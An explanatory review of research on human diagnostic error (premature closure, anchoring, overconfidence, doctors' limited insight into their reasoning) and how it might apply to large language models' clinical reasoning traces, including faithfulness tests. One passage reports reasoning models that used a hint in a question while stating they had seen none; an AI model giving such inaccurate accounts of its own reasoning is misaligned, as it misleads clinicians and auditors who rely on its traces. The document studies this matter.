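# Do AI clinical reasoning traces show the failure patterns known from human diagnostic error?

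## What is a diagnostic error, and what is a model's reasoning trace?

A diagnostic error is a missed, wrong or delayed diagnosis, or a failure to tell the patient what the diagnosis is. Researchers have studied such errors in doctors for decades and have described several habits of thought that seem to cause them, such as settling on an answer too soon. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce diagnoses too. Many of them first write out their reasoning in a passage called a reasoning trace, which reads much like a doctor thinking aloud. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether the same habits appear in these traces and whether a reviewer could catch them there.

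### What counts as an error

The usual definition comes from the US National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), which defines a diagnostic error as any failure to establish "an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem(s)" or to communicate that explanation to the patient. The report sets no deadline for "timely" because some diagnoses should take minutes and others reasonably take months. A working diagnosis that is still vague while tests are under way does not count as an error.

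This definition is based on the result, while some others are based on the process. The patient-safety researcher Hardeep Singh, for instance, asks whether there was a missed opportunity, meaning that someone could have done something different to reach the right diagnosis earlier. The process can fail even when the patient gets the right diagnosis, as when a radiologist overlooks something on a chest X-ray but the family doctor spots it. The National Academies call this a near miss. A careful doctor can also do everything properly and still be wrong, because the disease looked unusual or the patient gave misleading information. So whether a diagnosis is right is poor evidence of whether the reasoning was good.

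*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimated that 795,000 Americans a year die or suffer permanent disability because of a missed or delayed diagnosis, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. It multiplied the yearly number of new cases of dangerous vascular diseases, infections and cancers by published rates of error and harm, then scaled the result up to all diseases. The case numbers date from 2012 to 2014, and more conservative assumptions lower the total to 549,000, so the order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact figure. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) counted errors directly by reviewing the records of 347 patients on ordinary wards in Swiss hospitals, and found at least one diagnostic error in 52 of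 them, or 15%.

### A case of chest pain

*A Real Heartache* (Polevoi, 2012) discusses a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department after two hours of burning chest pain that spread to his back and left armpit. He was a heavy smoker, his father had had a heart attack at 49, and his blood pressure was 192/100.

A doctor assessing a patient with chest pain starts with a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain it, usually ranked by likelihood or danger. The dangerous conditions on the list, such as a heart attack, a tear in the aorta or a blood clot in the lung, share many symptoms with the harmless ones, such as acid reflux, inflamed rib cartilage or a panic attack.

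Each finding then moves possible diagnoses up or down the list. The man's blood pressure was the same in both arms, which counts somewhat against a torn aorta. His doctors read his electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) as unremarkable, and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, was normal.

Polevoi gives enough numbers to estimate roughly how much a normal ECG lowers the probability of a heart attack. About 15% of emergency patients with undiagnosed chest pain have an acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or the unstable angina that can precede one. A normal ECG has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 to 0.3 for a heart attack, so it multiplies the odds by that amount. This lowers the probability from 15% to roughly 2% to 5%, which is still far too high to ignore. The estimate is rough because the 15% includes the angina cases.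 The ECG in this case should lower the probability less than a normal one would, because careful inspection showed some non-specific changes. One early troponin test doesn't rule out a heart attack either, because the level can still be normal in the first hours.

The doctors then gave the man aspirin and nitroglycerin, a heart drug, but neither eased the pain. A mixture of antacid and anaesthetic relieved it. The emergency physician sent him home with a presumptive diagnosis of reflux. Two days later he came back in shock, and two days after that he died. The autopsy found a heart attack four days old, so it dated from about the time of his first visit.

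The missing step was what the National Academies call diagnostic verification. Once only one or two possible diagnoses remain, the doctor checks whether the leading one explains all the signs and fits the patient's risk factors, and whether a single diagnosis is enough. Polevoi writes that, by the standards of 2012, the man should have stayed at least six more hours for a second ECG and a second blood test. On a standard risk score, his chance of cardiovascular illness or death within 30 days was about 8%.

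### Four habits, and how well the case fits them

Premature closure is accepting a diagnosis and stopping the search for alternatives before the evidence justifies it. The discharge is a clear example, because a presumptive diagnosis became the final one without anyone running the tests that could have overturned it.

Confirmation bias is seeking or favouring evidence that supports the diagnosis already held. Polevoi himself uses this label here. Relief from the antacid seemed to confirm reflux, although several small studies had recorded the same relief in patients with blocked coronary arteries. The National Academies note more generally that a patient's improvement after a treatment does not prove the diagnosis behind it.

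Anchoring is giving early information too much weight when later information contradicts it. This case fits that definition less well. The doctors did take the burning quality of the pain as a sign against heart trouble, which the research does not support, but the test results that followed mostly agreed with their first impression. It would have been anchoring if a second troponin test had come back high and they had explained it away.

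Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds accuracy. According to the case report, the physician was "convinced" that the tests had ruled out the heart. A single case can't establish that he was overconfident, although it sounds that way, because a doctor who is 95% sure, and right to be, will still be wrong one time in twenty. Measuring calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often someone is right, takes many cases.

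UCSF's *Primer 3*, a teaching text on diagnostic reasoning, puts anchoring and premature closure in a single row of its table of biases, but the Betsy Lehman Center's *Cognitive Errors Taxonomy* (2023) lists them separately. Separating them is better for measurement, because an experiment can test when the search stops (premature closure) without testing whether new evidence changes the answer (anchoring), and vice versa.

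### When a habit is a failure signature

People attached all these labels after the autopsy, which leaves them open to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge reasoning more harshly once the bad outcome is known. Plenty of people with burning chest pain, a normal ECG and relief from an antacid do have reflux. Their doctors may have reasoned in exactly the same way, but no quality committee checks their records for premature closure.

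A failure signature is an observable pattern, in behaviour or in a record, that is more common when the diagnosis is wrong than when it is right. Identifying one requires measuring how often the pattern occurs in both wrong and right diagnoses, so finding it in cases that went wrong isn't enough.

Much of the evidence on doctors doesn't compare cases with errors to cases without them. Marx and colleagues found a failure or delay in considering the correct diagnosis in 40 of their 52 error cases, and too much weight on a competing diagnosis in 26. They coded these factors only for the patients with errors, so we don't know how often doctors of the other 295 patients also gave a competing diagnosis too much weight but made no error. The more common factor also nearly restates the outcome, since a doctor who misses a diagnosis has very often not considered it.

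Diagnostic error is also hard to measure. Researchers usually report agreement between reviewers as kappa, which runs from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). The two Swiss reviewers gave the same verdict on 86% of records, but their kappa was 0.43. Most records contained no error, and two people who mostly answer "no error" will often agree by chance.

### How a language model comes to write out its reasoning

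A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. It writes an answer one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, counts general-purpose models as medical when they are used clinically, and most of the models that researchers test on diagnosis are general-purpose.

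A model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text it produces before its answer. The simplest way to get one is to ask for it. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), adding a line such as "Let's think step by step" to a question makes a model write intermediate steps and dramatically improves its answers to complex problems. Developers can also train a model to produce traces. They fine-tune an ordinary model on worked examples of reasoning, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to higher scores. *Critique of impure reason* gives OpenAI's o1 series as an early example of these "reasoning models", which write a trace without being asked. The scores reward good answers or text that people prefer, but they don't measure whether the trace accurately records how the model reached its answer.

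How much of the trace users can see depends on the model. DeepSeek R1, which is openly available, shows it in full. Several commercial models show only a summary or nothing, which limits who can audit them.

Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, gave R1 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and it got 93 right. A clinician read the traces behind the seven wrong answers and found anchoring and too little attention to alternatives, among other faults. These labels have the same problem as the Swiss ones, because the team did not look for anchoring in the traces behind the 93 right answers. The team did compare trace length across all the answers, and longer traces were more often wrong. Length is therefore a possible sign of error, but the study gives no such support for anchoring. With only seven errors, both conclusions are tentative.

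### Trace, rationale and faithfulness

A rationale is the explanation that a model or a doctor gives with an answer or after it. "Atypical pain, normal ECG, relief from antacid" in a discharge note is a rationale. A model can produce a long trace and then a short rationale for the user, and the two may not match. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, cites work by Xiong and colleagues that found the internal trace may be the more faithful of the two. A finding about traces therefore may not hold for rationales, or the reverse.

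Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace or rationale reflects what determined the answer, while plausibility is how convincing it sounds. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) traces this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg in 2020. The distinction matters a lot in medicine, where the natural way to check a trace is to have a doctor read it. A doctor can tell whether the reasoning is medically sound, but not, from reading alone, whether the model used it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes earlier experiments in which reasoning models demonstrably used a hint in the question, yet their output stated that they had seen no hint.

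Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly, so they use perturbation tests, in which they change the case or the trace and check whether the answer and the reasoning change accordingly. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four that Lanham and colleagues developed for traces. Experimenters ask for the answer without any reasoning, insert a mistake into the reasoning, reword it, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same with filler, the model did not need the reasoning to reach it. These tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that their results can vary across tasks and models.

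### Three separate questions

Suppose a researcher turns the chest-pain case into a vignette, a written patient case used to test diagnosis, and ends it just before the discharge. A model answers "reflux". Its trace includes the burning pain, the normal tests and the antacid, and one line dismissing a heart attack. This looks like premature closure, but whether it is depends on three things that are easy to confuse.

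A researcher can test whether a model closes prematurely using only its answers, by revealing the case in stages, asking for a differential diagnosis at each one, and checking whether the model drops the heart attack before the evidence allows it. Some model studies instead use "premature closure" to mean giving an answer when the evidence supports none, as when a multiple-choice question omits the correct option. This failure to abstain is a different error, because a model can make it after weighing every alternative carefully, and can also close too early on a case that has a correct answer.

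Readers can check whether a reasoning trace names alternative diagnoses and gives reasons for dropping them, but the text can mislead in either direction. A model might list six conditions by default when the answer was never in doubt, or write two lines about a case that it would have handled correctly however much new evidence was added.

*Does the trace reflect what determined the answer?* The man in the case had a history of depression, and the National Academies note that clinicians sometimes attribute new physical symptoms to a patient's mental illness. Suppose the researcher deletes the depression from the vignette and the model now answers "possible heart attack", though neither trace mentioned depression. Then the original trace left out something that determined the answer, even if it looked sensible to a cardiologist. If she instead deletes the antacid and the answer stays the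 same, the trace's sentence about the antacid may not have contributed to the answer.

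## What do studies of doctors show about premature closure and overconfidence?

Later papers on premature closure often cite *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), in which Mark Graber and colleagues studied 100 errors involving internists (specialists in adult medicine). They found the errors through autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospitals' own quality reviews, and voluntary reports. They read the records, interviewed the doctors where possible, and listed everything that seemed to have contributed to each error. Ninety of the cases involved an injury to the patient, including 33 deaths.

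Seven of the errors were nobody's fault. In the other 93 cases, the team counted 548 contributing factors, or about six per case. System problems, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, contributed to 65% of the cases and cognitive problems to 74%, so nearly half had both. Premature closure was the most common single cause, while faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

These figures, like the Swiss ones on contributing factors, come only from errors, and the ranking may also depend on which cases the researchers pick. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, doctors worked through five cases of hormone disease and got 52 of 111 diagnoses wrong. Premature closure was the main cause of error in only one case, an adrenaline-producing tumour, where it accounted for six of the eight wrong answers. The main cause was missing knowledge in another case and mistaking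 one disease for another in a third.

### An experiment on premature closure

Graber's team inferred premature closure from records after the fact. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to measure it directly. They tested two explanations of how a misleading detail leads to a wrong diagnosis, which differ in how long people should take over the case. If people close prematurely, they should accept the diagnosis that the detail suggests and hurry through the rest of the case. If the detail instead sets up a conflict between two plausible diagnoses, they should slow down to weigh them.

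The participants, 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates, each diagnosed 12 vignettes based on real patients. The team tried to mislead them with a "salient distracting finding", a detail that strongly suggests a disease the patient doesn't have. The education researcher Silvia Mamede and others had already tried this method on residents (doctors in specialist training). One vignette describes a 45-year-old lawyer with pain in his upper abdomen. He has drunk heavily for years, his liver feels irregular, and he has spider-shaped blood vessels on his chest, which all fit the correct diagnosis of cirrhosis. The distracting finding is that he had an operation for prostate cancer five years ago and has had no recent check on it, which could lead a student to answer "recurrent prostate cancer".

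Each vignette had three versions: the finding came at the beginning, came at the end, or was absent. Every student diagnosed four vignettes in each version and never saw the same case twice. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software timed each screen. The student then gave one diagnosis, which two experts scored as 1 (correct), 0.5 (partly correct) or 0.

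| Distracting finding | Mean accuracy | Errors that matched the finding | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 |

The misleading finding cut the students' accuracy by more than half when it came first and by over a third when it came last. They also gave the diagnosis it suggested more than twice as often, so it did more than confuse them. The difference in accuracy between the two positions was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that misleading information does more harm when it comes early.

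Students spent 11% less time per word when the finding came at the beginning than when it was absent. The drop was largest on the physical examination screen, which came straight after the history. Premature closure would be expected to speed up reading in this way, whereas a conflict between diagnoses would be expected to slow it down. Reading time did not differ significantly between the version with the finding at the end and the version without it, which makes sense because students had little left to read by then.

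However, the contrast between early and late is weaker than it sounds. The late average is exactly halfway between the other two. Only the early version differed significantly from the version without the finding, and Al Essa and colleagues report no direct comparison of early with late. They also report averages for each version, but not whether the students who sped up on a case were the ones who got it wrong. Fast reading can't be called a failure signature until a study shows that they were.

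The instructions are another problem. The team told the students to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible, and added that the first impression is often correct. This comes close to encouraging premature closure, and the team accepts that it may have amplified the effect. They also note that experienced doctors might respond differently from students, although residents in earlier experiments showed a similar pattern of accuracy and errors.

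Confirmation bias could produce the same timings, so reading time alone can't distinguish it from premature closure. A student who reads on only to check for signs of prostate cancer also saves time, but unlike a student showing premature closure, she is still looking for evidence.

Haste isn't a dependable sign of bias either. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, tried to mislead Dutch residents by first showing them a similar-looking case with a different diagnosis. These residents spent slightly longer on the cases meant to mislead them, 79 seconds against 76. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because they used different kinds of misleading information and different participants. But an auditor who looked only for haste would have missed the effect in the second.

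### How little confidence falls on hard cases

Al Essa and colleagues think premature closure follows from doctors' confidence in an early, wrong idea, and don't regard it as a separate bias. If they are right, it matters a lot whether doctors' confidence drops when they are likely to be wrong.

The psychologist Ashley Meyer, with Hardeep Singh and others, tested this in 2013 on 118 general internists in the United States. Each doctor diagnosed two easier and two harder vignettes, presented in four stages from the history to the definitive tests. After each stage, the doctors listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. *Bold and Wrong*, a podcast from CRICO, the malpractice insurer of the Harvard medical community, describes one vignette of each kind. In the easier one, a 60-year-old man has had cramping abdominal pain for three weeks, with anaemia, weight loss and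 hidden blood in his stool. In the harder one, a 68-year-old man has fever, fatigue, aching joints and shoulder pain, but no swelling.

The doctors got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 on a ten-point scale. If we read those ratings as 72% and 64%, the doctors were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. The ratings aren't quite probabilities, and people tend to avoid the ends of such scales, but an average of 6.4 is hard to reconcile with 5.8% accuracy on any reading.

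Meyer's team also asked the doctors what further help they would want before seeing the definitive results. More confident doctors asked for fewer tests. On the harder cases, the doctors asked for more reference materials but generally not for more tests or consultations. Singh told CRICO that "when physicians most needed help, they actually didn't seek it out". That is a little too strong, because they did ask for more reference materials, but those wouldn't reveal a finding that only a test or a specialist would uncover.

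The result on the hard cases is better evidence that doctors can't tell when a case is misleading than that they are overconfident in general. Suppose a doctor is right 65% of the time when a case looks a certain way, and rates her confidence in those cases at 6.5 out of 10. She is perfectly calibrated, but she will look very overconfident if an experimenter gives her only the misleading cases of that kind. The smaller gap between confidence and accuracy on the easier cases is some evidence of general overconfidence.

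Berner and Graber (2008) had already made the broader claim in *Overconfidence as a cause of diagnostic error in medicine*. They accept that doctors make most diagnoses quickly and automatically, and that most of these are correct. But they put the error rate as high as 15%, and many doctors find it inconceivable that their own rate could be that high. According to a passage quoted by CBS News, doctors believe that errors happen but "are made by others who are less skillful or less careful". Berner adds that the misdiagnosed cases are often the ones that seemed routine, which fits Meyer's later results.

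The philosopher Quassim Cassam cautions in *Diagnostic error, overconfidence and self-knowledge* (2017) that even if overconfident doctors do make more errors, someone still has to show how the confidence causes them. Meyer's experiment suggests one way this could happen, in which a confident doctor orders fewer tests and so never sees the result that would have changed her mind. But the experiment recorded what the doctors asked for and did not test whether getting it would have corrected the diagnosis. Cassam also doubts that doctors can cure their own overconfidence by learning about it, because overconfidence makes itself harder to notice.

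### Does feedback improve calibration?

Meyer compares doctors with weather forecasters, who learn from constant feedback how confident to be. Doctors often never find out what happened to a patient after the visit. The obvious remedy is to tell them, and several trials have tested this with trainees and students.

In the first study, Nederhand and colleagues gave doctors and students three practice cases, told some of them the correct diagnoses, and then tested everyone on three new cases. Those who had received feedback had confidence that better matched their accuracy. But the cases were easy, and *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) suggests that participants may have noticed they were usually right and set their confidence accordingly, without judging each case.

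Kuhn's team gave harder cases to 69 Dutch trainees in general practice, whose average accuracy was only 0.42. Half of them saw the correct diagnosis after each of 12 cases. Feedback produced no overall improvement. The trainees who received it were just as overconfident in their wrong diagnoses as the others, and more underconfident in their right ones. This difference comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated, but it suggests that feedback made the trainees more cautious in general without helping them tell right diagnoses from wrong ones.

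In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) found that feedback did improve calibration on chest X-rays. They randomised 125 medical interns to receive no feedback, a verdict of right or wrong, or the correct diagnosis with an explanation. After 20 X-rays, the interns diagnosed ten more without help. Calibration was measured with R², which shows how closely confidence and accuracy vary together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). R² was 0.05 without feedback, 0.12 with verdicts and 0.19 with explanations.

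R² is a slightly odd choice here, since someone who is always 30 points too confident could still score a perfect 1. The averages are more informative. Without feedback, the interns were right 49% of the time and rated their confidence at 57 out of 100. With explanations, they were right 68% of the time and rated it at 64. The gap narrowed mostly because the interns became better at reading X-rays. Staal and colleagues say it's unclear whether the interns' judgement of their own accuracy improved. Feedback made no difference to calibration on difficult X-rays, although the test included only two.

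So feedback seems to help with the cases where doctors need it least. Trainees in these trials did not learn to recognise the hard cases they were getting wrong.

### Biased habits or missing knowledge?

Researchers disagree about why doctors make these errors. The emergency physician Pat Croskerry and others blame habits of thought. They start from the theory that people think in two ways, one fast and intuitive and the other slow and analytical. Fast thinking relies on mental shortcuts that usually work but sometimes mislead, and errors happen when doctors don't use slow thinking to check the result. On this view, doctors should learn to recognise the situations that produce bias and slow down in them.

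Geoff Norman, Henk Schmidt and Silvia Mamede attribute diagnostic errors more to missing knowledge. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues agree that there are two ways of thinking, but give knowledge the central role in both. Doctors who don't know what separates two similar diseases will confuse them whether they think quickly or slowly.

The first side can cite Graber's 100 errors, since reviewers attributed only around 3% of them to gaps in knowledge. It can also cite experiments in which irrelevant information changes the diagnosis. In *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability*, Phang, Ravani and colleagues (2015) gave 55 residents vignettes and added features that are typical of a disease but don't help distinguish it from the alternatives. These features shouldn't change the probability of the disease, but they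 nearly tripled the odds that residents diagnosed it. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019), a reply to Norman, defends teaching doctors about cognitive biases.

Norman's side replies that reviewers can see what went wrong in an old case but usually not why. Mamede and colleagues give an example from Graber's study. A doctor diagnosed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a patient whose white blood cell count was steadily high because of a bone marrow disorder. The reviewers classified this as giving a finding too much weight. But the doctor may not have known that the marrow disorder could look like this, in which case the error came from a gap in knowledge rather than a fault in reasoning.

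The teaching experiments mostly favour the knowledge side. In three studies, teaching students or residents to recognise biases did not improve their diagnoses. In another experiment, a checklist that asked doctors whether they had considered the flaws of heuristic thinking brought no significant benefit, while a list of 25 possible diagnoses for the case improved accuracy. Several trials found no difference in accuracy between doctors told to be thorough and doctors told to be quick, although severe time pressure made novices less accurate in one study. Structured reflection on the evidence for and against each diagnosis seems to help, but Norman's side attributes this to the knowledge it brings to mind.

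*'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct evidence. Availability bias means favouring a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. The team gave 91 Brazilian residents a two-hour exercise on diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. For each case, the residents listed the findings for and against several diagnoses, picked out the findings that best distinguished the diagnoses, and compared their lists with experts' lists. A week later, they read a case of hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease, then diagnosed new cases that looked similar but had other causes.

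On these misleading cases, residents who had studied the relevant group of diseases scored 0.40 and the others 0.24. The others had done the same exercise a week earlier, but on different diseases. Two hours of practice in carefully comparing diagnoses therefore didn't protect them from being misled, which makes the trial better evidence for the role of knowledge than a comparison with no training would have been.

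The Dutch experiment supports the same conclusion. Mamede and colleagues gave 62 residents up to two seconds to say whether each of a series of findings belonged to a disease. Across four misleading cases, residents who did well on the discriminating findings gave the suggested wrong diagnosis an average of 0.35 times, compared with 0.97 times for those who did worse. The two groups had similar clinical experience, so years in practice would not have distinguished them.

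These results are less certain than they first appear. Trying to mislead the Dutch residents did not significantly increase such errors overall, and even among those with less knowledge the increase fell just short of significance. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* describes a similar attempt with residents at several hospitals that did not produce the bias. Most of the positive evidence also comes from overlapping groups of researchers who use written cases.

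The two explanations are compatible. Norman's side accepts that biases and gaps in knowledge probably both contribute, but disputes how much each one matters. Schmidt and Mamede, who worked on the premature closure experiment, believe that misleading findings cause errors mainly when knowledge is limited. That experiment can't settle the dispute, because the students scored 0.27 even without any distraction and so had many gaps in their knowledge.

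### What the dispute predicts for a system with wide knowledge

A language model with very wide medical knowledge would be a good test of both theories. If biased habits cause most errors, wide knowledge should offer little protection. A model that has learned similar shortcuts from human text should give the wrong diagnosis when a vignette contains a distracting finding, even if it can describe the correct disease accurately when asked. Warning it about the bias should help.

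If missing knowledge is the main cause of the model's errors, distracting findings should have little effect on its diagnosis of diseases where its knowledge is strong. Its errors should cluster around diseases where its knowledge is weak, and supplying the findings that distinguish those diseases should help more than a warning about bias.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as knowing a disease. Mamede's teams tested residents on, or taught them, the specific findings that separate one disease from its look-alikes, and did not measure how many diseases they had heard of. The Dutch residents had to recognise these findings almost instantly. A model might list every sign of cirrhosis on request and still fail to use them in the lawyer's case. Norman's side could then attribute the failure to a lack of the right kind of knowledge, and Croskerry's side could attribute it to a bias that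 overrode the model's knowledge.

An experimenter can reduce this ambiguity by deciding in advance how to tell a lack of knowledge from other causes of error. She could first quiz the model on the findings that distinguish cirrhosis from recurrent prostate cancer, then give it the lawyer's case with and without the history of prostate cancer. If the model passes the quiz, diagnoses cirrhosis when the history is left out, and switches to cancer when it is included, a lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the error.

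## How reliable are doctors' accounts of their reasoning, and reviewers' judgements of it?

Much of what researchers know about how doctors reason comes from doctors' own accounts and from reviewers who judge the reasoning afterwards. Graber's team, for instance, used records and interviews. This evidence is most useful if doctors know what led them to a diagnosis and if reasoning that looks good on paper usually leads to the right one, but both assumptions are doubtful. Reviewers' judgements also have problems.

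### Plausible reasons and real ones

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when the experimenters asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

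Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. But even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said the swinging cord had helped. Some people had first seen a weight twirling on a cord, a hint Maier had found to be useless. All of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

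Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their judgements by picking a plausible cause, based on general beliefs about what influences such judgements, rather than by observing the real one. On this theory, people's explanations are right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. A doctor who suspects a heart attack because of an abnormal ECG will probably report her reason correctly. If she dismisses a heart attack because the patient has a history of depression, she probably won't report that reason, because it doesn't sound like a good medical one.

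These experiments show that people can be sincerely wrong about their reasons, but they don't measure how often doctors are. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. Critics replied that people have some access to the causes of their judgements, and that studying when they have it would be more productive.

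### Comparing what doctors say with what they do

Judgement analysis can test this for an individual doctor. A researcher gives the doctor many cases whose features vary independently of each other, and records a decision on each one. She then fits a regression, which finds the weights that best predict the doctor's decisions from the features:

rating = constant + (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

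Once the researcher has put all the features on a common scale, a weight of 0 means that a feature had no influence on the decision, and a weight near 1 or −1 means that it dominated. She can then ask the doctor how much each feature mattered and compare the answers with the weights. The method resembles a perturbation test on a language model, in which researchers also change the case to find out what matters.

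*General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (Evans, Harries and colleagues, 1995) used this method on 35 family doctors in and around Plymouth, England. Each doctor rated how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug to each of 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol, described by 13 features. The doctors then rated how much each feature had affected their decisions.

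| Feature | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Doctors for whom the regression found this effect (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Patient wants treatment | 27 | 16 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Evidence of arteriosclerosis | 28 | 6 |

The doctors believed they had used many more features than they had. They were usually right when they said a feature hadn't mattered, but their claims that a feature had mattered were unreliable. They also gave diabetes and family history the same median importance, 7 out of 10, although diabetes influenced nearly three times as many doctors. Evans and colleagues suggest that doctors know these risk factors are medically relevant but can't weigh so many at once. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory, because a doctor who names the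 textbook risk factors is giving plausible reasons.

The table somewhat exaggerates the gap. It counts only statistically significant effects, and with 130 cases per doctor, a weight below roughly 0.15 would usually not be significant. The average weight for family history was 0.06, so some of the doctors who said they used it may have used it a little. The regression also adds up each feature's separate effect, so it could understate a feature that mattered only in combination with another. But neither problem easily explains why the doctors rated diabetes and family history as equally important.

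A weighted sum can describe doctors' judgements quite well. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, family doctors in Ireland assessed patients with chronic back pain. Weighted sums accounted on average for 78% of the variation in each doctor's ratings of severity and 71% of the variation in ratings of future disability, but the doctors were not necessarily adding up weights in their heads. Evans and colleagues also cite Kirwan and colleagues, who found that rheumatologists too had widely differing policies and little insight into them. None of this research on insight directly concerns diagnosis, though a doctor choosing between diagnoses also has to combine many findings.

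### What thinking aloud can show

The doctors in Plymouth explained their reasoning only after they had finished, so they may have forgotten or invented some of it. In think-aloud studies, doctors say what they are thinking as they work. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended this method, arguing that people can report what they are currently attending to even if they can't explain why they did something. *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (Hurlburt, 1990) presents their dispute with Nisbett and Wilson as typical of the polarised debate about introspection. The two positions are partly compatible, since Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked people why they had done something.

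*GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values* (Backlund, Skånér and colleagues, 2004) applied the method to the same kind of decision that Evans had studied. Twenty family doctors thought aloud about six cases as more information appeared, then decided whether to prescribe a drug. The researchers coded which piece of information each statement referred to and whether the doctor took it as a reason for or against prescribing. Some doctors treated smoking as a reason to prescribe and others as a reason not to.

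The regressions in Plymouth had shown the same split, with smoking making three doctors more likely to prescribe and 11 less likely. Some of the doctors said that treating cholesterol was a waste of money while the patient still smoked, and others said they would withhold the drug to get the patient to stop. So doctors' accounts can reveal a disagreement that affects their decisions, along with possible reasons for it.

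Thinking aloud can't show how much a finding affected a decision. A doctor might mention family history in every case and make exactly the same decisions without it. A finding the doctor doesn't mention may still have had an effect, because the doctor may not have noticed its influence or may not want to admit to it. Backlund and colleagues also concluded that the doctors' handling of the information was compatible with a search for reasons or arguments. If the doctors were searching for reasons, some of what they said may have been to justify a decision they were already leaning towards.

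### Good notes and right diagnoses

A doctor could give a completely honest account of their reasoning and still have reached the wrong diagnosis. Such accounts would nonetheless be useful to auditors if better written reasoning went with fewer errors, but researchers need a way to score written reasoning before they can test this.

*Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool* (Schaye, Miller and colleagues, 2021) presents one such score, the Revised-IDEA (R-IDEA), designed to give trainees feedback on their hospital admission notes. The letters of IDEA stand for the score's four parts.

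| Part of the note | What earns points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | One point each for key risk factors, the main complaint, its time course, and precise medical terms or concepts | 0–4 |
| Differential diagnosis | One point if the list or its ranking is only implied, two if both are explicit | 0–2 |
| Explanation of the leading diagnosis | One point for one objective finding, two for two or more | 0–2 |
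| Alternative diagnoses explained | The same, for at least one alternative | 0–2 |

The team tested the score on 252 notes by 30 trainees at a New York hospital. Three doctors independently scored 50 of the notes, and their intraclass correlation was 0.84. This statistic is 1 when raters give each note identical scores, and close to 0 when their disagreements are much larger than the differences between notes. When the team used an earlier version of the tool with less specific instructions, the correlation was only 0.55, but that was on just 15 notes. The trainees did worst at explaining alternative diagnoses, averaging 0.49 points out of 2.

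A note can score highly even if its diagnosis is wrong. The raters saw only part of each note, without the rest of the patient's record, and checked whether it showed reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate. Suppose the doctor in the chest-pain case had written: "60-year-old heavy smoker with two hours of acute burning chest pain. Most likely reflux; heart attack less likely. Antacid relieved the pain and nitroglycerin did not. ECG and troponin normal, which argues against a heart attack." This note would score 10 or close to it, although the patient was having a heart attack. A note that gave only the correct diagnosis, "Heart attack", would score very badly.

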